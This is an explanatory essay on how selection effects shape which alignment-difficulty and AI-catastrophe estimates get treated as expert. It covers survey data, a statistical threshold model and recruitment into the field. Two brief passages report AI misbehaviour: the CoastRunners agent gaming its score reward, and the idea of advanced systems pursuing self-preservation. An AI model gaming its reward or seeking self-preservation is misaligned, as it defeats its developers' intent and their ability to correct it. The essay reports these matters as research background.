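# Selection effects in whose judgment about alignment difficulty counts as expert

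## What alignment difficulty is and who gives estimates of it

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. People who work on AI disagree widely about how hard this will be for the advanced systems that companies are trying to build. Some expect ordinary engineering to solve the problem, while others expect every known method to fail when failure would do the most harm. Part of the disagreement is between professional groups, as alignment specialists, machine learning researchers in general, staff of AI companies and professional forecasters tend to give different answers.

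In 2016, researchers at OpenAI produced a small example of misalignment when they trained a program to play CoastRunners, a video game in which players steer a speedboat around a course. They wanted the program to win races but rewarded it for the game's score, which players raise by hitting targets along the route. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, knocking them down each time they came back, while the boat caught fire and rammed other boats. It never finished the course, but it scored about 20% higher than human players on average. The program had successfully learned to earn the reward it was given, but that reward was a poor stand-in for what the researchers wanted.

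The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that this problem gets worse with more powerful systems. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the argument as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Anyone watching the boat could see the fault and rewrite the reward, but that remedy is much weaker when a system does work that its overseers cannot evaluate, or when a single failure does irreversible damage.

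Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to align advanced AI before anyone deploys it. A problem that would take thirty years to solve is very hard if the systems arrive in five, so any estimate of difficulty depends on how much time is available. Difficulty also has no natural unit. One could ask how likely it is that today's methods will carry over to more capable systems, or how many years of research a solution would take. Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to compare the problem with others in AI, and 36% called it "harder" and 21% "much harder". Large surveys rarely ask about difficulty itself, and even these answers give little idea of whether a solution will come in time.

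### Why a catastrophe estimate is not an estimate of difficulty

Most of the numbers in circulation answer another question. A catastrophe estimate, informally "p(doom)", is a person's probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent harm. For a catastrophe that comes about through misalignment, several things have to happen in turn, and the estimate is the product of their probabilities:

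P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(U given A) × P(D given A and U) × P(N given A, U and D)

Here A is the arrival of advanced AI within the period in question, and U is that developers have no working way to align it by then. D is that somebody deploys it all the same. N is that nobody corrects the failure before the harm becomes permanent. Only U concerns alignment difficulty. (Catastrophe through deliberate misuse of AI would need a term of its own, and many survey questions are broad enough to include it.)

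Two people can agree completely about how hard alignment is and still give very different estimates of catastrophe, because they disagree about the other terms. Suppose both put A at 90% and U at 50%. One thinks that competition makes deployment 80% likely and that correction fails half the time, which gives an estimate of 18%. The other trusts companies and governments to hold back, puts deployment at 20%, and thinks only 5% of failures would escape correction. That gives an estimate of 0.45%, one-fortieth of the first. It is just as easy to construct an example in which two people give the same estimate of catastrophe but hold opposite views of the difficulty.

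Real disagreements are partly like this. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting exercise. AI experts put the chance of AI-caused human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, so they agreed on the first term and still differed eightfold on extinction. They also differed on whether humanity can coordinate and regulate AI development, and on how resilient the world is to catastrophic risks in general. These differences bear on deployment and correction, so it is probably a mistake to read the 0.38% as a judgment that alignment is easy.

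Estimates also depend on the period they cover. Even people sceptical of AI risk gave a 30% chance of a catastrophic AI outcome when asked about the next thousand years. Someone who expects change to be slow can give a low figure for this century and still think the underlying problem is serious.

Catastrophe estimates are still usable as a proxy for beliefs about alignment difficulty, because a person who thinks alignment is very hard will usually give a higher estimate, other things equal. But other things are seldom equal, especially between groups that differ in training, politics and employer.

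### The four groups and their figures

An alignment researcher is someone whose main work is alignment or the prevention of catastrophic harm from AI. These researchers can claim to know the arguments, the proposed methods and the ways in which the methods have failed. But they have no experience of success or failure with the systems that matter, since nobody has yet had to align an AI far more capable than people. They may also know somewhat less about machine learning in general. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the safety researchers among them were more familiar with safety concepts than the other experts and slightly less familiar with empirical machine learning. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme, so the finding about machine learning is weak evidence.

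Machine learning researchers usually don't work on alignment. They know how people build and train AI systems, and they have watched earlier predictions about AI come true or fail, but many have spent little time on alignment itself. In Field's survey, 63% of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. A publication record in AI also doesn't show skill at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues say of their own respondents.

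AI company staff have evidence that others do not. The large laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months in advance (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). This also makes their warnings hard for others to check. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, think it reckless to ignore people with this access, but also call their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Staff also have money and reputation at stake. Critics say that talk of extinction raises company valuations and invites regulation that would favour the incumbents, but one could equally suspect people with shares in a company of playing down its dangers.

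Superforecasters are people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. They are the only one of the four groups that qualifies through a scored record of prediction. Most of the questions in that record were short-run geopolitical ones of familiar kinds, such as elections and conflicts, and most superforecasters have no technical background in AI.

The groups overlap. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, is both an alignment researcher and a company employee, and a survey of conference authors will also include people like him as machine learning researchers.

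Surveys or tournaments provide a headline figure for two of the groups. For alignment researchers and company staff, the table relies instead on individuals' public statements. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the literature on AI dangers, lists the figures used for alignment researchers.

| Group | Headline figure | Year | What the figure is the probability of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
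| Alignment researchers | 46% to 99.9% (four individuals) | List of 2025 | "Doom", with no shared definition or date | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Machine learning researchers | 5% (median of 1,321 answers) | 2023 | "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"; no date | Grace and colleagues |
| AI company staff | Above 10% (one individual, Hubinger) | 2026 | AI killing all humans within the next decade | VandeHei and Allen |
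| Superforecasters | 0.38% (group average) | 2022 | AI causing human extinction by 2100 | 80,000 Hours |

The figures in these rows are not directly comparable. One covers a decade, another runs to 2100, and the other two have no end date. Two rows concern extinction alone, while the question to machine learning researchers also covered a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* criticizes the word "doom" for the same ambiguity, since it can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more broadly.

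The figure also depends on whether a writer quotes the median or the mean. The 5% is the median answer from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run several times. The mean answer to the same question was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers, and a writer who wants a more alarming figure can accurately quote that one. Wording alone may change the answer about as much as some real differences of opinion do. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about catastrophe from human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. That event is narrower than catastrophe from AI advances of any kind, so it cannot be more probable, yet the median was twice as high. Each respondent saw only one version, so nobody gave inconsistent answers, but a reader should still hesitate to conclude much from a gap between 5% and 10%. The figures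 are also getting old. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a further round of the survey in 2024, with results "coming soon".

The two rows that rest on individuals are even weaker. Four well-known people are not a sample of alignment researchers, and the more systematic attempts have been small. For an earlier poll, announced in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, the organiser wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues, and 44 replied. For company staff, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Anthropic's employees and US adults, but its key findings concern capabilities and jobs and do not cover catastrophe or alignment. For example, 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

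### Why credentials do not settle the matter

Waiting to see who turns out to be right helps very little. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade and another gives 0.4%. If the decade passes without a catastrophe, which the first thought 90% likely and the second 99.6%, a reader who began evenly divided between them should move only to about 53 to 47 in favour of the second. If the catastrophe does happen, there may be nobody left to compare the estimates. Nearer-term evidence, such as how current models behave in tests, is relevant, but the groups disagree about how far it carries over to more capable systems.

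Readers therefore rely on credentials such as a research career in alignment, publications, a job at a leading laboratory, or a forecasting record. But the processes that award these credentials may have favoured people with a particular view of how difficult alignment is. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when membership of a group or sample depends on the opinion being measured, or on something correlated with it.

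The people with the most experience of the alignment problem are also the people whom selection has acted on, which makes their judgment of its difficulty hard to interpret. The same problem arises when a ferry's regular passengers are asked whether the crossing is unpleasant. They have made it hundreds of times and know it better than anyone, but people who get badly seasick now take the train, so the regulars would call the crossing tolerable almost regardless of how rough the sea was. They are honest and may well be right, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same agreement among people chosen at random to make the crossing.

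Selection can act at several points, the earliest being when people choose a field. People who think alignment will more or less take care of itself have little reason to make a career of it, and people who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build have a reason to avoid the companies that build it. Professions could therefore differ in their opinions before their members had learned anything from the work.

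Selection into a sample happens when a researcher chooses whom to ask and only some of those people answer. The clearest example comes from outside the four groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk, using a question adapted from ESPAI. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in ESPAI. People who attend such an event are presumably not representative of a wider group, and the paper lists self-selection as one likely cause of the gap, along with slightly different wording, the use of answer ranges where ESPAI had asked for a number, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. How much of the tenfold difference is due to self-selection is unknown.

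Public attention determines which people already in a group are heard by everyone else. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His thread drew more than 170 million views within days, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), an essay by a mathematician who considers such predictions irresponsible. Hubinger's figure in the table comes from a reply to that thread. In the same reply, he wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, which bears far more directly on difficulty than the percentage does. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts argued that the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight rather than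 panic.

An employee who thinks the work is going tolerably well does not resign over it, and a post saying so would not reach 170 million views. But Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that concern generally rises with seniority at AI developers. If so, the public warnings may understate what senior people think, though this is one insider's impression and no survey backs it. Very low estimates can attract attention too. The list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* runs from Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9% down to Yann LeCun's under 0.01%. Both men are famous partly for those views, while a little-known researcher whose estimate is 7% has no obvious way onto the list.

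## How selection shifts a group's average estimate

A simple statistical model shows how far selection can move a group's average even when every member is honest and reasons well. Suppose many people hear a little about advanced AI, and each estimates the probability of catastrophe. Some then go to work on the problem, and the rest do something else. The model compares the two groups when they split, before anyone has learned anything on the job.

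### The threshold model

Percentages are awkward for this purpose because they stop at 0 and 100 and place small probabilities close together, so 0.1% and 1% look similar although they differ tenfold. Statisticians therefore often convert a probability p to its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 5% has −2.94 and 95% has +2.94. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so opinions can spread evenly on both sides of a small probability.

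Each person's estimate, in log-odds, is

x = θ + e

Here θ (theta) is the centre of opinion in the whole population, and e is how far one person's estimate is above or below it. Someone may have a high e because they have an anxious temperament, or because the first article they read happened to be alarming. In the model, e follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero, so people are as likely to be above the centre as below it. Its standard deviation, σ (sigma), measures how widely opinions spread.

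People enter the field if x is above a threshold c, and stay out if it is below. The distance from the centre to the threshold, counted in standard deviations, is

α = (c − θ)/σ

Here φ(α) is the height of the standard bell curve at α, and Φ(α) is the share of its area to the left of α. So Φ(α) is the share of people who stay out, and 1 − Φ(α) is the share who enter.

To find how far the entrants lie from the centre on average, one adds up the deviations of everyone above the threshold and divides by their share. In units of σ, the sum is the area under zφ(z) from α upward. The slope of the bell curve at any point z is −zφ(z), so this area is simply φ(α). For people below the threshold the same reasoning gives −φ(α). The two averages are therefore

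Entrants: θ + σφ(α)/(1 − Φ(α))

Everyone else: θ − σφ(α)/Φ(α)

Now put in some numbers. Let θ be −2.94, which is 5%, and let σ be 1.5, which places about two-thirds of people between 1.2% and 19%. Let the threshold be 10%, or −2.20 in log-odds. Then α is 0.50, φ(α) is 0.352 and Φ(α) is 0.691, so 31% of people enter. Their average is −2.94 + 1.5 × 0.352/0.309 = −1.23, which is about 23%. The average of everyone else is −2.94 − 1.5 × 0.352/0.691 = −3.71, or about 2.4%. (These are averages of log-odds, converted back at the end. Averaging the percentages directly would give somewhat higher figures.)

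The gap is more than ninefold, wider than the gap between AI experts and superforecasters in the XPT. Nobody in the example reasoned badly, and everyone began with equally good evidence. A reader who saw only the two averages might easily conclude that the entrants knew something others didn't.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. Critics of alignment researchers sometimes suggest, plausibly, that nobody with an estimate below 1% would join them, but that threshold would raise the entrants' average only from 5% to 7%, because most people are above it anyway. With a threshold of 20%, entrants would average 35%. Selection also shifts the average less when people's estimates are closer together. If σ were 0.5 and the threshold 10%, entrants would average 12%.

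Selection also makes the group look more united than the population it came from. In the main example, the standard deviation among entrants is about 0.8, roughly half the original 1.5. A newcomer who talks to colleagues will find that most of them hold similar views and may take this agreement as confirmation, even though the threshold alone would have produced it.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses a problem with the same structure. Several people can each take an action that would affect everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each estimates the action's value with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, there is about a 50% chance that at least one person in a group of four acts by mistake. The group is biased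 toward acting, even though no individual's estimate is biased and all of them want what is best for everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues also point out that the highest estimate in a group tends to exceed the truth by more as the group grows, while the average does not. This matters for lists of well-known people with high catastrophe estimates. In a population centred on 5% with the same σ of 1.5, the most worried of ten people would estimate about 35% on average, and the most worried of a hundred about 69%.

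Any filter that depends on opinion will shift a group's average estimate, including the decision to answer a survey. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected ratings from 272 AI risk specialists, cautions that experts who volunteer for such work may be systematically more concerned than experts in general.

### Whether selection cuts both ways

If worried people leave general machine learning or forecasting to work on alignment, the average estimate among those who stay falls, as the minus sign in the second formula shows. A common argument is that these low estimates therefore deserve just as much suspicion as the high estimates of alignment researchers, but the two shifts usually differ in size.

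Suppose the threshold stays at 10%, but only one in a hundred of the people above it enters the field. The rest lack suitable skills, can't find a job in it, or prefer something else. If chance decides which people above the threshold enter, the entrants still average about 23%. But the average among everyone else returns to about 5%, because that group now includes nearly all of the worried people.

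The general rule follows from the fact that deviations from the centre sum to zero over the whole population. If w is the share of people who enter,

w × (entrants' shift) + (1 − w) × (everyone else's shift) = 0

If a fraction w of people enter, the average estimate among everyone else shifts by w/(1 − w) times the entrants' shift, in the opposite direction. This ratio is a little under one half when 31% of people enter and about 1/300 when 0.31% enter.

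| Who enters | Share of the population | Entrants' average | Everyone else's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone above 10% | 31% | 23% | 2.4% |
| Half of those above 10% | 15% | 23% | 3.7% |
| One in ten of those above 10% | 3.1% | 23% | 4.7% |
| One in a hundred of those above 10% | 0.31% | 23% | 5.0% |

Alignment is a small field compared with machine learning, so the people who left machine learning for alignment can hardly have changed the average opinion of those who remained. Departures could have a larger effect where the remaining group is also small. A community of forecasters could conceivably have lost half of its worried members to work on AI risk, which would have lowered its average estimate from 5% to 3.7%. That drop is noticeable, but much smaller than a move from 5% to 23%.

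A better version of the reply doesn't depend on who left, because machine learning may have its own entry filter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that career selection or an intuition that alignment is tractable could bias AI researchers toward lower estimates, while an appreciation of the technical challenges could raise them. If people who put the chance of catastrophe above 10% refuse to build AI, those who do build it average 2.4%, however many there are, because they all come from below the threshold.

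A filter this strict seems unlikely. Many people take up machine learning because it is interesting or well paid, and many chose it before they had thought about catastrophe. If the filter kept out only half of the worried people, machine learning researchers would average 3.7%. Selection could still distort both groups by a similar amount, but only if two separate filters had similar strength, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

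### When a biased group is still the better guide

θ is the centre of opinion in the population, and it may be wrong. Let t be the estimate, also in log-odds, that the best use of all the available evidence would produce. If t corresponds to 20%, the population is badly wrong at 5% and the entrants are nearly right at 23%. The entrants would be right by luck, because the filter selected people for being more worried and the population happened to be not worried enough. If t corresponds to 1%, the same filter has taken an estimate that was already too high and made it much worse. Evidence that selection raised a group's average therefore does not show that the average is too high.

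The entrants also go on to spend years studying the problem, and what they learn may be worth more than the bias costs. A standard way to weigh the two is the mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between an estimate and t. It has two parts:

Mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the group's average and t. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how widely members' estimates spread around that average.

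If one in a hundred of the worried enter and the population's centre of 5% is exactly right, a randomly chosen outsider has almost no bias and a variance of 2.25, so the mean squared error is 2.25. A new entrant has a bias of 1.71 and a variance of 0.60, so the mean squared error is 2.92 + 0.60, or about 3.5. At entry, the new entrant's estimate is therefore less accurate on average than the outsider's.

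Now suppose that studying alignment halves every entrant's error. The bias falls to 0.85 and the variance to 0.15, so the mean squared error is 0.73 + 0.15 = 0.88. The group's average is still too high, at about 11%, but an individual member is a much better guide than an individual outsider. Study has to remove only about a fifth of each entrant's error to make members as accurate as outsiders. That is a fairly small reduction, but whether studying alignment reduces error at all is an open question, and people can study hard and become more confident of a mistake.

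The comparison changes when many people are consulted, because averaging reduces variance but not bias. With three people from each group, the outsiders' average is already slightly better, at 0.75 against 0.78. With a hundred from each, it is far better, at 0.02 against 0.73. These figures do not justify polling the public about alignment, because they hold only if outsiders' errors are independent and centre on the truth. People who know little about a subject often know the same few things, which can lead them to make the same errors.

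Stock analysts are a useful comparison, because they have knowledge that outsiders lack and also choose what to give opinions on. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Trouble with Good News* (1997) describes research by Maureen McNichols and Patricia O'Brien on 523 analysts, who between them covered 3,774 companies. Analysts tended to take up a company when their information about it was favourable, and to drop it when the information was unfavourable. Gloomy forecasts therefore often went unpublished, and the published ones were persistently too optimistic. (Selection was probably not the only cause, since analysts also want to stay on good terms with the managers of the companies they cover.)

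Although the analysts' published forecasts were biased, their choices of which companies to cover contained real information. Return on equity, a measure of profit relative to shareholders' investment, was higher at companies they had just started covering than at those they already covered. It was lower at companies they dropped, and lower still at companies none covered.

Whether such knowledge outweighs the bias seems to depend on the kind of forecast. *A Re-Examination of Analysts' Superiority over Time-Series Forecasts of Annual Earnings* (Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues, 2012) compared analysts' forecasts with a "random walk" forecast, which assumes that a company's future earnings will equal its latest earnings. The random walk was more accurate over longer horizons, for smaller or younger firms, and when analysts predicted a fall or a large change in earnings. For earnings two and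 three years ahead, the best method was a simple extrapolation from the analysts' own one-year forecasts. The analysts' knowledge was therefore useful even at those horizons, but their explicit long-term forecasts added nothing to it.

The alignment of future systems looks more like the conditions in which analysts did badly, with a long horizon, a short history and a large predicted change. This is some reason to trust alignment researchers more on how the next generation of models will behave than on the probability of catastrophe. The comparison is limited, though, because last year's figure is a sensible starting point for forecasting earnings, while the equivalent for catastrophe is to predict none because none has happened. A forecaster who always predicted that would be right every time until the first catastrophe.

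### What it takes to correct the bias

Someone who knew the threshold and the spread of opinion could correct the entrants' average of 23% by subtracting the shift of 1.71 in log-odds, which would recover the 5%. In practice they know neither, and entry depends on many things besides opinion.

Entrants might try to make the correction themselves. In an auction, a sensible bidder offers less than the item seems to be worth, because winning means that everyone else thought it was worth less. Bostrom and colleagues recommend similar caution to people who could act alone. In one version of their model, where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. With two such people, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. Similarly, an alignment researcher could ask what people who saw the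 same early evidence but went into other work concluded from it, and move part of the way toward their view. But this requires some idea of how many such people there are and what they think, and a researcher rarely meets them through work.

An outsider who sees only the entrants' estimates can try to reconstruct the missing part of the bell curve from the rest. Hayes and Levine (2000) did this for stock analysts in *An Approach to Adjusting Analysts' Consensus Forecasts for Selection Bias*. They assumed that published forecasts came from a normal distribution with part of it cut off, and calculated which complete distribution would make those forecasts most likely. The mean of that distribution predicted earnings more accurately, and with less bias, than the mean or median of the published forecasts. It was no more closely related to stock returns, and Hayes and Levine suggest that investors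 may not have fully allowed for analysts' incentives.

This is encouraging, since their model is close to the one above and it worked. However, they could check the corrected forecasts against the earnings companies reported. Nobody can yet do the same for the alignment of systems more capable than people, so if the assumed bell curve were wrong, the corrected figure would be wrong too, and we couldn't detect the error by checking the outcome.

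In the 1970s the economist James Heckman developed a method that also uses information about the people who are missing. A typical application was women's wages. A researcher can observe the wage of a woman who works, but not the wage that a woman without a job would have earned, and women are more likely to work if they can earn more. Heckman's correction has two stages:

1. The researcher takes a sample that includes women with and without jobs, and uses characteristics such as their number of children to estimate each woman's probability of working.
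2. The researcher converts this probability into the ratio φ(α)/(1 − Φ(α)) from the threshold model, and adds the ratio as an extra variable to the equation that explains wages.

The ratio is close to zero for women who were almost certain to work and large for those who were unlikely to work. If the ratio helps to explain wages, selection has probably distorted the sample, and including the ratio removes the distortion.

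Heckman's approach also allows for a looser link between opinion and entry. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between a person's estimate and their overall inclination to enter the field, which will also depend on skills, friends, money and so on. The entrants' average becomes

θ + ρσφ(α)/(1 − Φ(α))

where α now depends only on the share of people who enter. If opinion alone decides, ρ is 1 and this is the threshold model again. Suppose that 3 people in 1,000 enter, with θ and σ as before. A correlation of 0.1 would put the entrants' average at about 8%, and a correlation of 0.4 would put it at about 25%. So in a small field even a moderate link between opinion and entry can shift the average a long way, and a reader who doesn't know ρ can't tell a mild distortion from a severe one.

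Estimating ρ for alignment would take data that are hard to get. Researchers would need the opinions, or at least the characteristics, of people who might have entered the field but did not. They would also need a factor that affects entry but not opinion. In the wage studies, the number of children can be that factor if it influences whether a woman works but not the wage employers offer her. For alignment, it might be the number of places a training programme could fund in a given year, which changes an applicant's chance of entering but presumably not what the applicant already believes. Without such a factor, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumption that the distributions are normal.

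Even a successful correction would apply most directly to the opinions people held when they entered the field. Estimates they give ten years later reflect both the original selection and what they have learned since. Routes into the field are also much more complicated than a single threshold.

### A bound from AI timeline forecasts

Even when the bias can't be corrected, it may be possible to estimate how large it could be. AI Impacts tried to do this for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Any estimate of alignment difficulty depends partly on those forecasts.

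The data came from a collection of public predictions made by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with AI risk. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts the people who made them into four groups. One of these is researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who aim specifically at human-level AI. For predictions made since 2000, the median years were:

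| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

About 85% of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date for human-level AI than the median AI researcher. Selection would produce this pattern, because people who think human-level AI is close have more reason to work on it. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace 2015) argues that this would happen even if everyone were reasonable and equally well informed, and that it is hard to imagine selection explaining none of the gap between AGI researchers and others in AI.

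AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* lists plausible causes of the gap besides selection, including wishful thinking and the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. These would also make AGI researchers' dates earlier. If every cause pushes in the same direction, selection can account for at most the whole gap, so the bias between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is at most about two decades. The bound for AI researchers and everyone else is several more decades, but it is very weak evidence because the "others" group has only six people.

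AI Impacts also concludes that most of the bias behind the gap should be in the AGI researchers' figure, because they are a much smaller group. This matches the threshold model, where the small group's share of the gap is 1 − w. The argument depends on the sizes of the fields, so the similar numbers of predictions in the table don't affect it.

The bound may fail because expertise could make estimates earlier or later, as AI Impacts acknowledges in passing. Suppose selection made AGI researchers' dates 30 years too early, and experience of how hard the work is then moved them 12 years later. The gap would be 18 years, about what the data show, but the selection bias would be 30 years, well above the supposed maximum. So two decades is a reasonable guess at the upper limit only if one thinks that working on AGI does not make people more sceptical about it.

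AGI researchers may also have given early dates because they were close enough to the work to see what was coming. Grace tried to use the shape of the data to distinguish between the explanations. Selection should make the AGI researchers look like the more optimistic part of the AI researchers, while the planning fallacy might shorten everyone's estimated wait by the same proportion. Expertise might rule out certain dates or draw the predictions into a narrower band. But these effects would all produce similar curves, and with so few predictions, each explanation fitted about equally well.

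Sorting people into fields by opinion does not distort an overall average if each field has its proper weight, because the shifts cancel. But of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80% were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those at AGI researchers in particular. The median forecast from such a collection will move by a decade or more depending on how many people from each group it includes, even if nobody changes their mind.

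## Who enters alignment research and who leaves it

People reach alignment research through several steps, which the threshold model reduces to one decision. At most of these steps, somebody chooses among candidates. Much of this recruitment is deliberate. *Building the field of AI safety*, a career guide, puts the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025, and attributes much of the growth to organisations that recruit and train newcomers.

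A count by organisation gives a similar total. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* bases its guess for each organisation's size on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The guesses add up to about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in the author's 2022 estimate. The technical figure includes some computer security and forecasting, so there are fewer alignment researchers in the strict sense. But readers thought that 40 people for Anthropic and 30 for Google DeepMind were too few. One noticed that the author's revisions of past years had all been upward, and suggested that the count might be missing a third to a half of the field.

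If the technical safety field really doubled in three years, at least half of its members joined in that time, though part of the rise comes from organisations that the earlier estimate left out. Many of the newer members have had little time to change their minds, so the beliefs people arrive with still have a large effect on opinion in the field.

### The route in

People usually enter alignment research after encountering the argument that AI could be catastrophic, often through effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. Asya Bergal works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder with roots in that movement. In 2023 Bergal's team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Bergal (2026) reports in *The case for AI safety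 capacity building work* that 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named effective altruism conferences. Another 11% named the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and one of the best-known pessimists about AI. These percentages are probably too high, because the team found respondents partly through organisations that run such programmes. They also mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022, and Bergal thinks newcomers now more often come to AI safety directly.

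People at this stage mostly read arguments that AI is dangerous. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, received a copy of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. Gabriel Wu, now on OpenAI's alignment staff, was given Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, when he arrived at Harvard. Students who find these books unconvincing have little reason to come back the following week, even though nobody turns them away, so the group gradually fills with people who found the books convincing.

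Those who stay may have understood something early. Some of the career stories Bergal collected fit this. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, had long thought that superintelligence would be frightening but did not expect it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined a reading group, made most of his close friends there, and became convinced that the problem was urgent as language models improved. The improvement in models was a good reason to change his mind and the new friendships were not, but they happened at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found AI safety weird and vague and expected to go into finance, until a year of safety internships changed his plans. Bergal picked these stories to show that recruitment works, so we can't use them to judge which path is typical.

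The early entrants correctly expected very capable AI at a time when most academics thought their community "very fringe", as the AI professor David Krueger puts it in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. This supports trusting their judgment about AI, but only indirectly their judgment about alignment, because a person can be right that powerful systems are coming and wrong about how hard they will be to control.

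The fellowships that follow reading groups are highly competitive. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) pairs new researchers with mentors for about three months. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 programme. Applicants first described their background, experience and motivation. MATS's advice to applicants lists "clear mission alignment", along with research ability, as a mark of the strongest candidates. An earlier call, *Apply to MATS 8.0*, describes the ideal applicant as someone who knows the material of an alignment course and strongly wants a career in AI safety research, though people could take the course after admission. Mentors later rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and, again, mission alignment, according to MATS's *What application features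 predict mentor-eval scores?* Agreeing that the problem is serious therefore helps candidates both in admission and in their later ratings.

People can think a problem is serious without thinking it is hard. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 3% can be highly motivated, since 3% of everyone alive is about 250 million people. MATS could therefore admit plenty of people with fairly low estimates. But the two beliefs are presumably somewhat correlated, and under strict selection even a weak correlation can raise the average estimate noticeably. If applicants averaged 23%, like the entrants in the threshold model, and their estimates correlated with their ranking at only 0.2, choosing the top 5.5% would raise the average to about 29%.

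Every field attracts people who think its subject matters, and nobody discounts seismologists' estimates for that reason. But seismologists have instrument records that their enthusiasm can't affect, and those who start with an exaggerated idea of how often large earthquakes happen soon correct it by checking them. Alignment researchers have no such record for systems more capable than people. The comparison with seismology is a fair defence against any charge of bad faith, but it gives no reason to think the bias is small.

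### Money and personal ties

Most alignment researchers outside companies depend on donors who worry about AI. US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding such work, according to Transformer, while Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI". (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) Bergal's team, which pays for recruitment and training, gave away over $150 million in 2025.

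This money may select for agreement with the donors, but it also attracts people who have no particular view. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Shazeda Ahmed, who has studied the field, told Hendrix (2024) about computer science professors who took grants from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. The professors used the grants to buy out a semester's teaching and regarded them as ordinary research money. Something similar happened in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model computes its answers. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) note in *Mechanistic?* that charities linked to effective altruism have given millions in grants for it. People who join for the funding, or because they enjoy the puzzles, make the field less selected by opinion than it would otherwise be.

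A common defence of alignment researchers is that they could long have had better pay and more status elsewhere. That sacrifice makes greed a poor explanation of why they entered the field, but it also strengthens selection by opinion, because people who thought the risk was small had less reason to make it. Nanda, for example, nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street, and Hobbhahn worried about whether safety work was financially responsible until he received a personal grant. Naomi Saphra compares academics' old suspicion of the field to the suspicion people feel toward someone recruiting for a religion. Even now, the stipend in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* is $15,000 for 12 weeks, or $65,000 a year at the same rate, plus housing and meals.

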